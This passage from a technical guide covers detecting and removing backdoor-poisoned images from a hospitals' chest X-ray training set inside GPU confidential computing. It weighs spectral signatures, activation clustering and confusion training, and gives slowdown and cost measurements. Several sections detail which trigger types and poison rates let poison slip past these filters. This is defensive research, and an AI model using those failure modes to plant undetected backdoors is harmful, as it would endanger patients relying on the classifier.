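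Activation clustering can use the same shortcuts when it reduces each activation to ten numbers. FastICA, the usual program for independent component analysis, finds the ten directions of greatest variation, rescales the data to have equal spread along them, and then rotates the result. Rotation doesn't change the distances that k-means uses, so the hospitals' program could skip both the rotation and the repeated passes through the data needed to find it, and still get the same clusters.

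Mini-batch k-means moves the two centres after each small random sample instead of after a full pass through the class, in steps that get smaller over time. If 5% of a class is poisoned, a sample of 1,000 contains about 50 poisoned examples, enough to pull a centre towards them. At 0.1%, it contains about one, and both centres may settle among the clean examples. Running the method from several starting points and keeping the split with the smallest total distance reduces this risk. But most jobs can use ordinary k-means, because after the reduction to ten numbers per example, the hospitals' "clear" class takes up 1.2 MB and a million texts take up 40 MB.

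**Pooling** averages a layer's output over several positions. For a 224-pixel image, the last block of ResNet-18 produces 512 numbers at each of 49 positions. Averaging them reduces the hospitals' table from 5.0 GB to 102 MB. If the bright mark changed the output at only one position, the average would contain one forty-ninth of that change, while random differences between positions would shrink only about sevenfold. Late layers combine information from much of the image, so the dilution is probably milder in practice. In a text, a short trigger may affect only a few of 512 tokens, so the choice of pooling matters more.

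**Lower precision.** Storing each number in two bytes halves the table. Of the common two-byte formats, half precision rounds a number by at most about 0.05%, and bfloat16 by up to 0.4%. This rounding is harmless unless a feature's average is large relative to its spread within the class. Near 100, adjacent values are about 0.06 apart in half precision and 0.5 apart in bfloat16, so a feature that varied by 0.1 around 100 would lose nearly all its variation in bfloat16. Subtracting an approximate class average before rounding avoids most of this loss.

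Two-byte numbers are a poor choice for running totals. In half precision, 2,048 plus 1 rounds to 2,048, so a program that counted the 30,000 "clear" X-rays one at a time would stop at 2,048. The format's largest value is 65,504, so the spectral score, which is a squared distance, would overflow for any example more than about 256 from the class average along the chosen direction. The program should therefore compute sums and products in eight-byte numbers, even if limited memory forces it to store the representations in two. With 4,096 features, the eight-byte covariance takes 134 MB, which fits easily in an H100's memory.

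## Time and cost in confidential mode

The hospitals' job fits on a single H100, so their main remaining concern is time. Filtering requires two training runs instead of one, and confidential mode slows both. Only the slowdown comes from the hardware, because filtering would also need the preliminary run on an ordinary server.

### Where the slowdown comes from

Confidential mode barely slows GPU arithmetic. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) timed matrix multiplication on a B300, a later relative of the B200, and measured 99.8% of normal speed. A chain of 96,000 multiplications that ran without contacting the CPU took 7,038 milliseconds instead of 7,029. Reading and writing the GPU's own memory was about 9% slower in one test.

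The delays arise when commands or data cross between chips. The table adds measurements by Asad and Grunseid and by Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*

| Operation | Hardware | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One kernel launch | One B200 | 3.45 µs | 15.7 µs | Asad and Grunseid |
| One kernel launch | B300 | 7.4 µs | 26 µs | Verma and Drean |
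| Copy from CPU to GPU | B300 | 55.5 GB/s | 11.3 GB/s | Yin and Wang |
| Sum numbers across GPUs | Four B200s | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s | Asad and Grunseid |
| Small write to another GPU | Four B200s | 3.7 µs | 14.5 µs | Asad and Grunseid |

**Kernel launches.** Each command travels encrypted to a controller on the GPU, adding about 12 µs per launch on one B200. Asad and Grunseid treat this as a minimum because a launch took about 31 µs when they configured eight GPUs as one group. University researchers Yang, Sonji and Jog (2025), in *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing in GPU-based Systems*, measured launches up to 5.31 times slower.

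To see how launch delays add up, Asad and Grunseid simulated one step of a language model generating text, which took 181 launches. Confidential mode slowed the step from 2.64 to 6.36 milliseconds. They then recorded the whole sequence as a CUDA graph, a list of kernels that the GPU replays on a single command, and the step took 2.59 milliseconds in confidential mode and 2.50 in ordinary mode.

**Copies between CPU and GPU** run at roughly 10 GB/s or less in confidential mode, about a fifth of the normal speed. Asad and Grunseid found that only about one processor core encrypts at a time for each GPU, so extra threads did not help, and with 16 threads the speed fell from 10.2 to 5.4 GB/s. Yang, Sonji and Jog measured encryption at 3.36 GB/s.

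Small copies also incur a fixed delay, whatever their size. In Yin and Wang's tests, copying 32 bytes from the GPU to the CPU took 40 µs instead of 17 µs. Some CPU-to-GPU copies took far longer because the program had to set up new staging memory each time. Copies that normally run in the background also blocked the CPU until they finished.

Researchers disagree about whether launches or small copies cause more of the slowdown. Asad and Grunseid attribute the slowdown of vLLM, a program for serving language models, to about 185 launches per step, each adding 12 µs. Yin and Wang traced 1.54 seconds of a 1.56-second slowdown in a vLLM test to 1,138 small copies, and they found no launch penalty in separate tests. The two pairs used different GPUs, models and software versions, so both could be right about their own systems. An engineer preparing the hospitals' program should check for both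 problems.

**Traffic between GPUs.** GPUs training one model together regularly combine their results in operations called collectives. Asad and Grunseid report a loss of about 10% in collective bandwidth, but the speeds they list imply losses of 16% for summing numbers across GPUs and 13% for an exchange in which every GPU sends different data to every other. Verma and Drean measured an 11% loss on Blackwell for large transfers, plus a delay of 10–15 µs for each exchange.

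Link encryption does not fully explain this delay. Verma and Drean found almost the same delay per exchange on Hopper GPUs, which send NVLink traffic unencrypted, and they suspect that NVIDIA's firmware does extra bookkeeping for each operation. The hospitals avoid the delay by using one GPU.

### How much slower training gets

The closest published measurement to the hospitals' job is in *Fastrack* (Wang, Rajat and colleagues, 2024). On one H100, confidential mode made ResNet training take 10% longer and inference 54% longer. Inference does less arithmetic for each image it copies, so copying takes a larger share of the time.

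The larger measurements involve language models on eight GPUs. Asad and Grunseid trained two of their company's own models on B200s. Verma and Drean fine-tuned public models on H200s and B300s, first updating every weight and then using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. They measured throughput, the amount of work done per hour. A run that loses 32.3% of its throughput takes 1/0.677, or 1.48, times as long.

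Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) report much larger slowdowns in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*. On four GPUs, they found that training took 8.68 times as long on average and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. They emulated the encryption between GPUs because NVIDIA had not released drivers for the arrangement they wanted to study.

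The table converts all these results to a time multiplier, m, which is the time in confidential mode divided by the time in ordinary mode.

| Hardware | Training job | m | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | ResNet | 1.10 | Wang, Rajat and colleagues |
| Eight B200s | 43-billion-weight mixture of experts | 1.11 | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s | 41-billion-weight model, 16-bit numbers | 1.13 | Asad and Grunseid |
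| Eight B200s | Same model, 8-bit numbers | 1.24 | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight H200s | Gemma 4 31B, full fine-tuning | 1.22 | Verma and Drean |
| Eight H200s | Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | 1.48 | Verma and Drean |
| Eight B300s | Llama 3.3 70B, full fine-tuning | 1.27 | Verma and Drean |
| Eight B300s | Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | 1.42 | Verma and Drean |
| Four GPUs, emulated encryption | ResNet-50 | 3.29 | Lee and colleagues |
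| Four GPUs, emulated encryption | GPT-2-XL, default settings | 41.6 | Lee and colleagues |
| Four GPUs, emulated encryption | GPT-2-XL, larger exchanges | 3.03 | Lee and colleagues |

The emulation probably explains most of the gap between Lee and colleagues' results and the others. They wrote their own encryption programs and ran them on the GPU's general-purpose cores, while NVIDIA's hardware may have dedicated circuits for encryption. They checked their programs against a real H100, and the training times agreed within 16%, but that test used one GPU, so it involved no traffic between GPUs.

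A rough calculation also suggests that the largest figure is too high for real hardware. Lee and colleagues count 1,704 encryption or decryption operations per training step for GPT-2-XL on four GPUs, where each GPU trains its own copy of the model on different examples and the GPUs then average their gradients. If each operation added the 15 µs that Verma and Drean measured for a whole exchange, the total would be about 26 milliseconds. That could make a step 41.6 times slower only if the step normally took less than a millisecond, which is far too short for a model of this size. Losing 10–20% of the bandwidth would not account for the rest of the slowdown either.

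The paper's advice about exchange size is more reliable than its absolute numbers. The experiments used PyTorch, which groups gradients into buckets and exchanges each bucket when it is full. Raising the bucket size limit to 400 MB cut the number of exchanges for GPT-2-XL from 145 to 9. The encryption overhead of each exchange was 1.6 times as large, so the total overhead fell by 90%. Training with a method that splits the model's weights among the GPUs took only 21% longer on two GPUs.

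The remaining gap, between 10–13% on B200s and 18% or more in Verma and Drean's runs, is harder to explain. Asad and Grunseid's steps lasted 2 to 16 seconds in ordinary or confidential mode, long enough that fixed overheads took up little of each step. Verma and Drean's steps were probably shorter, since their Llama recipe trains on SQuAD, which pairs short passages with questions. Software also matters. When Asad and Grunseid served models on a single B200, the loss ranged from under 1% to 39%, depending mainly on how the serving program handled copies and launches.

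Both teams work for companies that sell confidential computing, Confidential.ai and Tinfoil, so they have a commercial reason to find small slowdowns. This makes Tinfoil's 32.3% slowdown more credible, though it comes from one run in each mode. Asad and Grunseid's 10–13% is for a carefully tuned system, so a team using standard recipes should probably plan for Verma and Drean's numbers instead.

NVIDIA has published performance losses of 1.0–7.5% for inference with optimised software on a B300 server. These figures are a poor guide to the overhead of a training run.

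### Why cheaper runs pay a higher relative tax

People usually save money on a preliminary run by training a smaller model or using LoRA. Both reduce the arithmetic, which confidential mode hardly slows, but leave most of the kernel launches and data copies in place.

Suppose a training step needs 500 kernel launches. At Asad and Grunseid's single-GPU speeds, the CPU takes 1.7 milliseconds to issue them in ordinary mode and 7.9 in confidential mode. The CPU can queue launches while the GPU works, so if the arithmetic takes 50 milliseconds, the GPU is rarely idle and the slower launches add little to the step. If the model is so small that the arithmetic takes 5 milliseconds, the GPU finishes each kernel before the next one arrives, and the step takes about 7.9 milliseconds instead of 5, or nearly 60% longer.

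In inference tests, too, larger models lose less speed. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, ran three language models on one H100, one request at a time. The 8-billion-parameter model lost 6.85% of its speed, the 14-billion-parameter model lost 4.58%, and the 70-billion-parameter model had no measurable loss. Verma and Drean report similar losses on a single H200, with 8% for an 8-billion-parameter model and 1% for a 70-billion-parameter one.

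The number of weights is only a rough guide to the slowdown. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports that response time rose by 21% for Mistral-7B and by 27% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has over four times as many weights. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture of experts that uses only about 3 billion of its weights for each token, so it probably does less arithmetic per launch than Mistral does. Larger batches increase the arithmetic per launch, so the hospitals' ResNet-18 could still keep the GPU busy by processing 256 images at once, even though it has only 11 million weights.

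LoRA had the largest relative slowdown in Verma and Drean's tests, losing 32.3% of its throughput on H200s, compared with 18.0% for full fine-tuning. LoRA does less arithmetic per step, but the program still has to manage each step, so that work takes up a larger share of the running time. LoRA can still be faster overall. If full fine-tuning took 10 hours in ordinary mode and LoRA took 5, these losses would raise the times to 12.2 and 7.4 hours, and LoRA would save 39% of the time instead of 50%.

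The hospitals should expect similar results from a small preliminary model. It will usually save money, though less than a test on an ordinary GPU suggests, and it may miss a trigger that the final model learns.

### The budget

Take the time for one unfiltered training run on an ordinary GPU as 1. The filtered job needs a preliminary run, a final run and an extraction pass, in which every example goes through the preliminary model once. The total in confidential mode is

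**(2 + f) × m**

where f is the cost of the extraction pass. A training step runs the model forwards to make predictions, then backwards to work out how each weight should change. Verma and Drean put the backward pass at roughly twice the work of the forward pass, so a forward pass over the whole data set costs about a third of an epoch. For a run of E epochs, f is about 1/(3E).

Suppose the hospitals' unfiltered run takes 60 minutes for 30 epochs on an ordinary H100. Then f is 1/90, or 0.011, and the Fastrack result gives an m of 1.10. The total is 2.011 × 1.10, or 2.21, which is 133 minutes:

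- 60 minutes for the run the hospitals would have needed anyway
- 61 minutes for the preliminary run and extraction
- 12 minutes for confidential mode

In this example, the filter adds five times as much overhead as the hardware protection. The next table applies the same formula to language models trained for three epochs, where f is 0.111.

| Job | m | Cost of filtering, 2 + f | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
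| Eight B200s, 16-bit training | 1.13 | 2.11 | 2.39 |
| Eight H200s, full fine-tuning | 1.22 | 2.11 | 2.57 |
| Eight B300s, full fine-tuning | 1.27 | 2.11 | 2.67 |
| Eight B300s, LoRA | 1.42 | 2.11 | 3.00 |
| Eight H200s, LoRA | 1.48 | 2.11 | 3.12 |

A five-hour LoRA run on eight ordinary H200s uses 40 GPU-hours. Filtering the data and running everything in confidential mode would raise that to about 125. These totals come from multiplying separate measurements, and the m values were measured in runs without a filter.

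The formula leaves out a few smaller effects. The final run trains on less data, and if spectral signatures deleted 4,500 of the hospitals' 50,000 X-rays, the total would fall from 2.21 to about 2.11. LoRA skips the gradients of the frozen weights, which shortens its backward pass, so extraction takes longer relative to training. This raises f to about 1/(2E) and the H200 total from 3.12 to 3.20. Extraction is inference, for which Wang, Rajat and colleagues measured a 54% slowdown instead of 10%. The larger slowdown hardly changes the total over 30 epochs, but with a single epoch it would raise the total from 2.57 to 2.71.

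Extra preliminary runs add much more to the total than any of these corrections. Training three preliminary models with different seeds would raise the hospitals' total to about 4.4. A separate run with planted triggers would add another 1.1. Activation clustering's reclassification test would also add 1.1, unless the hospitals kept the model trained for that test as their final one. SPECTRE's CPU time would add to this total.

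### From GPU-hours to a bill

Cloud providers may charge different hourly rates for confidential and ordinary GPUs. If the confidential rate is p times the ordinary one, the hospitals pay (2 + f) × m × p times what an unfiltered run on ordinary GPUs would cost. At equal rates the multiple is 2.21. A 20% premium, chosen only as an example, would raise it to 2.65, adding more than twice as much to the bill as the 10% slowdown does.

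Rates vary by provider, region and length of commitment, so the hospitals should use current quotes for both machines. The quotes should cover the whole virtual machine, because the job needs CPU cores and memory as well as a GPU.

The minimum rental can add more to the bill than the premium or the slowdown. If the hospitals had to rent a whole eight-GPU server, their job would take 2.21 hours on one GPU, but they would pay for 17.7 GPU-hours. They should first check whether another provider offers a confidential VM with a single H100. If not, they could use the spare GPUs for extra preliminary runs with different seeds at almost no additional cost.

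### Reducing the slowdown

The first step is accurate timing, which is harder in confidential mode. NVIDIA disables detailed GPU profiling there because timing information could leak secrets, and Asad and Grunseid found that one of CUDA's standard timers could return negative durations. The engineer can profile the program on an ordinary GPU with public X-rays, then compare total run times with confidential mode on and off. Restarting the machine before each timing run also helps. One of Asad and Grunseid's early tests showed a 16% slowdown when the true figure was 2%, because an earlier job had left the GPU in a bad state.

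Larger batches would reduce the share of time spent on launches, because the GPU does more arithmetic per step with roughly the same number of launches. Batch size also affects what a model learns, so the hospitals should use the same size for the preliminary and final runs.

The program should record CUDA graphs, each of which replaces hundreds of launches with one. Verma and Drean found that turning graphs off in vLLM added 25–35 percentage points to the slowdown when generating text. Asad and Grunseid's simulation suggests that a training loop could benefit too, though both results come from inference. Graphs need inputs of a fixed size, so the program should drop or pad the last, smaller batch of each epoch.

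The hospitals' shrunken X-rays total 2.5 GB, which fits easily in an H100's memory. The program can copy them once at the start, in about a quarter of a second at 10 GB/s, and do all later preparation on the GPU. Many training programs instead convert each image on the CPU to three colour channels of four-byte numbers and copy it again in every epoch. That would move 30 GB and take 3 seconds per epoch, which is a small part of a two-minute epoch but about 15% of a 20-second epoch for a small preliminary model.

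Data sets too large for GPU memory need regular copies, so it is worth testing copies from both pinned and ordinary memory. Programmers normally use pinned memory, which the operating system keeps in a fixed place so that the GPU can read it directly, but ordinary memory can be faster in confidential mode. On a B300, Verma and Drean found that confidential mode cut the speed of pinned copies from 55.7 GB/s to between 4 and 11 GB/s, while copies from ordinary memory fell only from 19.2 to 15.0 GB/s.

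Several processes can also share the copying, because each opens its own connection to the GPU with its own encrypted channel. Yin and Wang reached 34 GB/s on a B300 this way. Opening eight connections took them 5.2 seconds, so a program should open them once and reuse them. It should also run copies in a separate thread so that they don't block training. When Yin and Wang made the equivalent change in vLLM on an H200, throughput rose by 6–7%.

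Many training loops send the loss to the CPU after every step, which forces the CPU to wait for the GPU. The program can wait less often by adding up the losses on the GPU and reading the total every hundred steps.

CUDA's unified memory, which lets the CPU and GPU use the same addresses and moves data between them when needed, is best avoided in confidential mode. Yang and Jog (2026), in *LÆGIS*, attribute significant extra delay in that mode to it. In the earlier study by Yang, Sonji and Jog, the worst case with unified memory ran more than 164,000 times slower, so a program that depends on it could stall completely.

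The hospitals should finish the preliminary run and extraction before starting the final run, because alternating between models means reloading them through the encrypted link, which is slow. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) repeatedly swapped language models in and out of one H100. Ordinary mode handled 45–70% more requests than confidential mode, mainly because of this loading time.

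The same applies to representations. The hospitals' 102 MB table can stay on the GPU throughout scoring. Keeping every token for a million texts would take 4.2 TB, and copying that at 10 GB/s would take seven minutes per pass, so pooling the tokens saves time as well as memory.

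## Deciding what to delete when nobody can see the data

Confidential mode slows the hospitals' job, but it should not make their classifier less accurate. If accuracy does drop, the likely cause is that nobody checks which X-rays the program deletes.

### Accuracy lost to the hardware

There is little reason to expect confidential mode to reduce a classifier's accuracy, because the GPU does the same arithmetic on the same plaintext with the mode on or off. No published study seems to have tested this directly. The closest evidence is that CalTrain's networks matched the accuracy of unprotected ones, though CalTrain used an older CPU enclave.

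Ordinary differences between training runs would also make a hardware effect hard to see. Tamang trained five networks on clean CIFAR-10 with different seeds, and their accuracy averaged 77.9% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. On clean chest X-rays, the average was 86.6% and the standard deviation 3.0 points. Five runs in each mode could therefore reveal a hardware loss only if it were at least about one point on CIFAR-10 or about four points on X-rays. One of Tamang's poisoned X-ray runs scored only 46.8%, worse than always guessing "pneumonia", and he doesn't know why, but an engineer might well have blamed the hardware if it had happened in an enclave.

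A stricter test is to train once in each mode, with the same seed, software and deterministic settings. The weights should be identical, which the engineer can check by comparing their hashes. This is easy to do on public X-rays before the job starts.

Confidential mode could still lower accuracy indirectly if the hospitals respond to the slowdown by training for fewer epochs or choosing a smaller model. They should count that as a budget decision, since the same time limit could force the same choice on an ordinary GPU.

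### The removal budget on CIFAR-10

Suppose an attacker has added 250 poisoned images to one of CIFAR-10's ten classes, and nobody knows which class. Spectral signatures deletes images from every class, 1.5 times as many as the assumed upper bound on the number of poisoned images. The table shows the result for four guesses at that bound, assuming the poisoned images have the highest scores in their class.

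| Assumed bound | Deleted per class | Deleted in all | Share of the set | Clean images deleted | Poisoned images left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 150 | 1,500 | 3% | 1,350 | 100 |
| 250 | 375 | 3,750 | 7.5% | 3,500 | 0 |
| 500 | 750 | 7,500 | 15% | 7,250 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1,500 | 15,000 | 30% | 14,750 | 0 |

Even with a perfect guess and a perfect ranking, 93% of the deleted images are clean, mostly because the target class is unknown. If it were known, the filter would delete 375 images, only 125 of them clean. With open data, a person could also check all 3,750 deleted images in about five hours, at five seconds each, and restore the clean ones.

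Deleting clean images did no measurable harm in Tran and colleagues' experiments. After filtering and retraining, their ResNets averaged 92.68% accuracy over 18 runs with 250 poisoned images and 92.70% over 18 runs with 500, compared with 92.67% for a network trained on clean data. If Tran and colleagues deleted images from every class, as their algorithm specifies, the filter removed 7.5% and 15% of the training data, respectively.

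They did not test a bound of 1,000, and it is unclear how much a 30% deletion would reduce accuracy. The closest measurements are from the spoken-command test described earlier, where the final model reached 85% accuracy after one filter deleted 24% of the clean recordings and 71% after another deleted 43%. The two filters chose different recordings, so the drop may not be due only to the amount deleted.

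Guessing too low is more dangerous than guessing too high, at least on a large and fairly uniform data set. A bound of 100 leaves at least 100 poisoned images in place, and in Wang and colleagues' test about 32 were enough to keep a backdoor working. But a high guess can also fail. In tests in *PiDAn* (2022), deleting the 15% of images with the highest spectral scores removed less than half of the poison on ImageNet photographs and less than 30% on traffic signs, and the retrained models still had high attack success rates.

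In *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) measured how much clean data each filter deletes, including when the data contains no poison. The table shows some of their results, averaged over three runs.

| Data and attack | Spectral: poison caught | Spectral: clean images deleted | Clustering: poison caught | Clustering: clean images deleted |
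|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | – | 15.0% | – | 3.5% |
| CIFAR-10, small patch | 100% | 4.2% | 100% | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10, blended image | 91.8% | 4.2% | 65.6% | 3.6% |
| CIFAR-10, pattern derived from a trained network | 18.0% | 4.5% | 0% | 3.5% |
| CIFAR-10, trigger differs per image (WaNet) | 87.2% | 48.0% | 94.8% | 3.8% |
| Traffic signs, none | – | 39.1% | – | 7.1% |
| Traffic signs, small patch | 98.0% | 38.3% | 97.0% | 7.1% |

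Spectral signatures deletes a fixed budget of examples per class whether or not the data is poisoned, so the losses in its column mostly reflect that budget. The heavy losses on traffic signs probably arise because some signs are much rarer than others, so the same budget removes a larger share of their examples. The hospitals would have the same problem if they added a rare diagnosis to their labels, since a budget of 2,250 would delete every X-ray in a class of 2,000.

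A budget set as a percentage of each class avoids wiping out small classes but protects them less against poisoning. If an attacker added 200 poisoned images to a rare class of 800 clean ones, a budget of 7.5% would delete 75 images and leave at least 125 of the poisoned ones.

### The rarest patients

The clean images that a filter deletes are the unusual members of each class, not a random sample, and deleting them can do damage that average accuracy doesn't show.

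Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Like Oil and Water* on two image collections with known minority groups. In Waterbirds, which has 4,795 training images, the rarest group is water birds photographed on land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity faces sorted into blond and not blond, the rarest group is blond men. The researchers poisoned 1% of each training set with mislabelled images that carried a trigger.

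One method designed to help minority groups clusters the representations within each class and gives the smallest cluster extra weight in training. On Waterbirds, that cluster contained 98.5% of the poison, 93.4% of the rarest group (water birds on land) and only 12.5% of the common groups. Choosing the number of clusters by silhouette score still left most of the poison and the rarest birds together. A poison filter that deleted the smallest cluster would therefore have deleted nearly all the water birds on land.

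They also ran a real poison filter, EPIc, which repeatedly drops images that affect the model's weights in ways few other images do. It removed poisoned images and images from the rarest group at similar rates. On CelebA, accuracy on the worst-served group was 40.5%, compared with 54.8% when the researchers stopped EPIc from deleting minority images. Overall accuracy was 94% both times, and both versions defeated the attack. With the same kind of attack on Waterbirds, the gap for the worst-served group was 3.2 points, smaller than the variation between runs.

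This study did not include either 2018 filter, so the size of the loss may not carry over to them. The clustering method it tested is still close to activation clustering, since both look for a small group among the representations of one class. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) describes a similar weakness in its own filter, which tracks changes in training loss and may be more likely to treat small classes as anomalous.

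Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues suggest that a clean reference set with every group equally represented might help a filter tell minority-group data from poisoned data, though they expect such a set to be hard to collect. Five hospitals are better placed than most to collect one, since each could contribute a few dozen vetted X-rays from children, from patients with implants and from every scanner it uses.

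### When one hospital is different

Suppose each hospital sends 6,000 images labelled "clear" and 4,000 labelled "pneumonia", and one honest hospital uses an older scanner that shifts the representations of all its images. Its 6,000 images make up 20% of the "clear" class, and the attacker's 1,500 make up 5%. By the earlier formula for the variance a separate group adds to a class, the scanner adds 0.16Δ² and the poison about 0.048Δ², where each Δ is that group's distance from the rest. If the two shifts point in unrelated directions, the scanner affects the top spectral direction more than the poison does once its shift is a little over half as large as the poison's.

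Spectral signatures would then delete the 2,250 "clear" images furthest out along the scanner's direction. Nearly all of them would come from the honest hospital, which would lose over a third of its images of healthy patients, and most of the poison would stay. Activation clustering would probably split off the same hospital. With a size limit of 10% it would flag nothing, and with a limit of 35% it would delete all 6,000 images, missing the poison either way.

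The program can group the images differently for scoring and still train the preliminary model on all of them. The table assumes a bound of 1,500 and a perfect ranking.

| Grouping | Poison's share of its group | Images deleted | Clean images deleted | What can hide the poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 3% | 2,250 | 750 | The difference between pneumonia and healthy lungs |
| By class | 5% | 4,500 | 3,000 | Differences between hospitals |
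| By class and hospital | 25% | 22,500 | 21,000 | Differences within one hospital |

Pooling the hospitals' data appears to require fewer deletions, but that depends on a perfect ranking, which is unrealistic because the greatest variation in the pooled data would almost certainly be between sick and healthy patients. Scoring each hospital separately removes the variation between hospitals' scanners and makes the poison a larger share of the data at the attacked hospital. By the lemma in "Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks", the required distance between the clean and poisoned groups then falls from about 11σ to 4.9σ. However, the attacker might be at any hospital, so the program must apply the full deletion budget at all ten, which removes 45% of the data.

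Activation clustering suits separate scoring better because it can flag nothing at the four honest hospitals. But its size limit would have to rise above 25%, and Chen and colleagues saw clean classes split as unevenly as 70/30, which leaves only the narrow range between 25% and 30%. Each hospital also adds two more chances of a false alarm from k-means.

A compromise would be to subtract each hospital's average from its "clear" images and score the whole class together. This cancels any shift that affects all of a hospital's images and keeps the deletions at 4,500. It also weakens the poison's signal, because the 1,500 poisoned images have pulled their hospital's average towards them. About four-fifths of the variance they add would remain. The correction fails if poison makes up nearly all of one hospital's images in a class, or if a hospital has two different scanners. These figures are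 calculations, and the method needs testing on public X-rays from several sources before anyone relies on it.

### Choosing a threshold blind

Most of these choices require knowing roughly how much poison to expect. *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (2024) argues that a good threshold depends on the poison rate, the attack and the data set, and that setting one without knowing them is "almost impossible". Published detection rates can understate this difficulty. The experiments in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019) apply activation clustering only to the attacked class and always delete the cluster with more poison, an assumption the paper acknowledges is highly optimistic. Inside the enclave, the program has to choose the class and the cluster itself.

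The spectral gap may provide a simple test. In Tran and colleagues' results, the first singular value was 1.14 times the second for clean cats and 1.07 times for clean birds. With poison, the ratios rose to 1.83 and 1.34, so a cut-off of 1.2 would have sorted all four classes correctly.

The poisoned classes probably held 500 mislabelled images each. Scaling the cat figures down gives a ratio of about 1.4 for 250 images and 1.1 for 100, which is no higher than for clean cats. These estimates are optimistic because they assume the model learns a rarer trigger equally well. The old scanner would also produce a large gap without any poison. The ratio is most useful for deciding which classes to leave alone. If the hospitals' "pneumonia" class looked as even as a clean public one, the program could skip it and keep 2,250 X-rays it would otherwise delete, at the risk of missing a small attack.

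Chen and colleagues suggest a fixed silhouette cut-off between 0.10 and 0.15, based on ten classes that they scored with and without poison. A cut-off of 0.10 flags eight of the ten poisoned classes and three of the clean ones. A cut-off of 0.12 flags the same number of poisoned classes and no clean ones, while 0.15 flags only six poisoned classes and no clean ones. The best value is 0.12, but picking it required knowing which classes were poisoned. In *PiDAn*'s tests on other attacks, a cut-off of 0.10 caught just over half of the poisoned classes and wrongly flagged about half of the clean ones, while higher cut-offs missed more of the poison. Chen and colleagues also tried the gap statistic, another measure of whether two clusters fit better than one, and had little success with it.

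Fitting the threshold to the scores can also fail when poison is rare. One common approach fits two bell curves to the scores and treats the smaller as poison, but *ASSET* (2023) explains that when poison is rare, both curves tend to settle on the clean examples. *ASSET* instead sets aside the half of the data with the most suspicious scores, assuming an attacker controls less than half, so that only clean examples remain to show what normal scores look like.

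One advantage of fixing the threshold before the hospitals release their keys is that the share of poison it misses can be bounded without knowing the poison rate. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) proves this bound for thresholds chosen independently of the data. If a threshold would miss a fraction α of the poison in the long run, the chance that it misses more than a fraction α + t of n poisoned examples is at most exp(−2nt²). For 1,500 poisoned X-rays, the chance of missing five percentage points more than expected is below one in a thousand.

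The risk from chance is therefore small, and the main uncertainty is α, which the hospitals can measure only on poison they make themselves with images from elsewhere. The guarantee also assumes that the examples are independent, and it covers the filtering step but not the backdoor's strength in the final model.

The program could require both filters to agree, deleting an image only if activation clustering flags it and its spectral score is in the top 10% of its class. Tamang tried this on chest X-rays with 5% of the set poisoned. Clustering alone caught all 235 poisoned images with no false positives, while the joint rule caught 145.

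The loss comes from the 10% limit. The target class held 1,449 images, so only about 145 could be in its top 10%, and all of those were poison. At the hospitals' 5% of the target class, the limit would leave enough room for all the poison. The joint rule would also delete fewer clean images in a false alarm. In the CIFAR-10 run where clustering flagged 1,731 clean images, the rule could have deleted at most 500 per class. The joint rule cannot catch an attack that one of the filters misses completely.

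### Planted poison

The program can also set the threshold using the check suggested for the preliminary model, in which it plants its own trigger. It would choose the value that recovers most of the planted images.

Qi and colleagues' results show that a filter's performance on one trigger can be a poor guide to its performance on another. Testing only with a small patch on CIFAR-10 would suggest that both filters catch all the poison while deleting only 2–4% of the clean images. When the trigger was a pattern derived from a trained network, one filter caught 18% of the poison and the other caught none, while deleting about the same share of clean images. The hospitals should plant several kinds of trigger and set the threshold by the worst result, though an attacker may still have used a different kind.

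A single calibration run can also mislead. Activation clustering caught 65.6% of the blended-image poison on average, with a standard deviation of 46.4 points over three runs. Two runs that caught about 98% and one that caught nothing would produce those figures. A hospital that calibrated on one of the good runs could expect the filter to catch nearly all the poison when it might catch none.

Qi and colleagues' own method, confusion training, builds planted data into the detection itself:

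1. Train a model on the suspect data as usual.
2. Continue training on a mixture of suspect images and a small set of trusted ones, giving the trusted images random wrong labels and more weight.
3. Flag every suspect image whose label the model still predicts.

The wrong labels erase what the model learned about ordinary images but leave the link between trigger and label intact. The rule needs no estimate of the poison rate. Across 20 combinations of attack and data set, the method caught at least 94% of the poison and deleted at most 3.5% of the clean images. On unpoisoned data, it deleted 2.2% of CIFAR-10 and 3.3% of the traffic signs.

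The hospitals would need some trusted X-rays (Qi and colleagues used 250 to 2,000 images for CIFAR-10), but the model trained in step 1 can label them. Having only two classes may cause trouble, because the method draws new wrong labels for every batch so that the model cannot memorise them, and the only wrong label for a "clear" X-ray is "pneumonia". Some guesswork also remains in other settings, such as the weight on the trusted images and the number of rounds, which the engineer would have to fix in the rehearsal.

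### Retraining comparisons

Exclusionary reclassification was the most accurate rule in Chen and colleagues' tests, but the old scanner is a harder case than any they tried. The new model would be trained without the suspect cluster, and therefore without any images from that scanner, so it might misclassify many of them. If it classified more than half of the honest hospital's healthy patients as having pneumonia, the rule would label their images as poison.

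The program can guard against deleting legitimate images by also measuring how the deletion affects accuracy. Before training, it sets aside some images from each hospital, then uses them to compare models trained with and without the suspect cluster. Removing real poison should leave accuracy on these images roughly unchanged. If accuracy falls sharply at only one hospital, the cluster probably contained patient images that the model needed. Comparing with a third model, trained after deleting the same number of images at random, would show how much of the fall is due to having less data.

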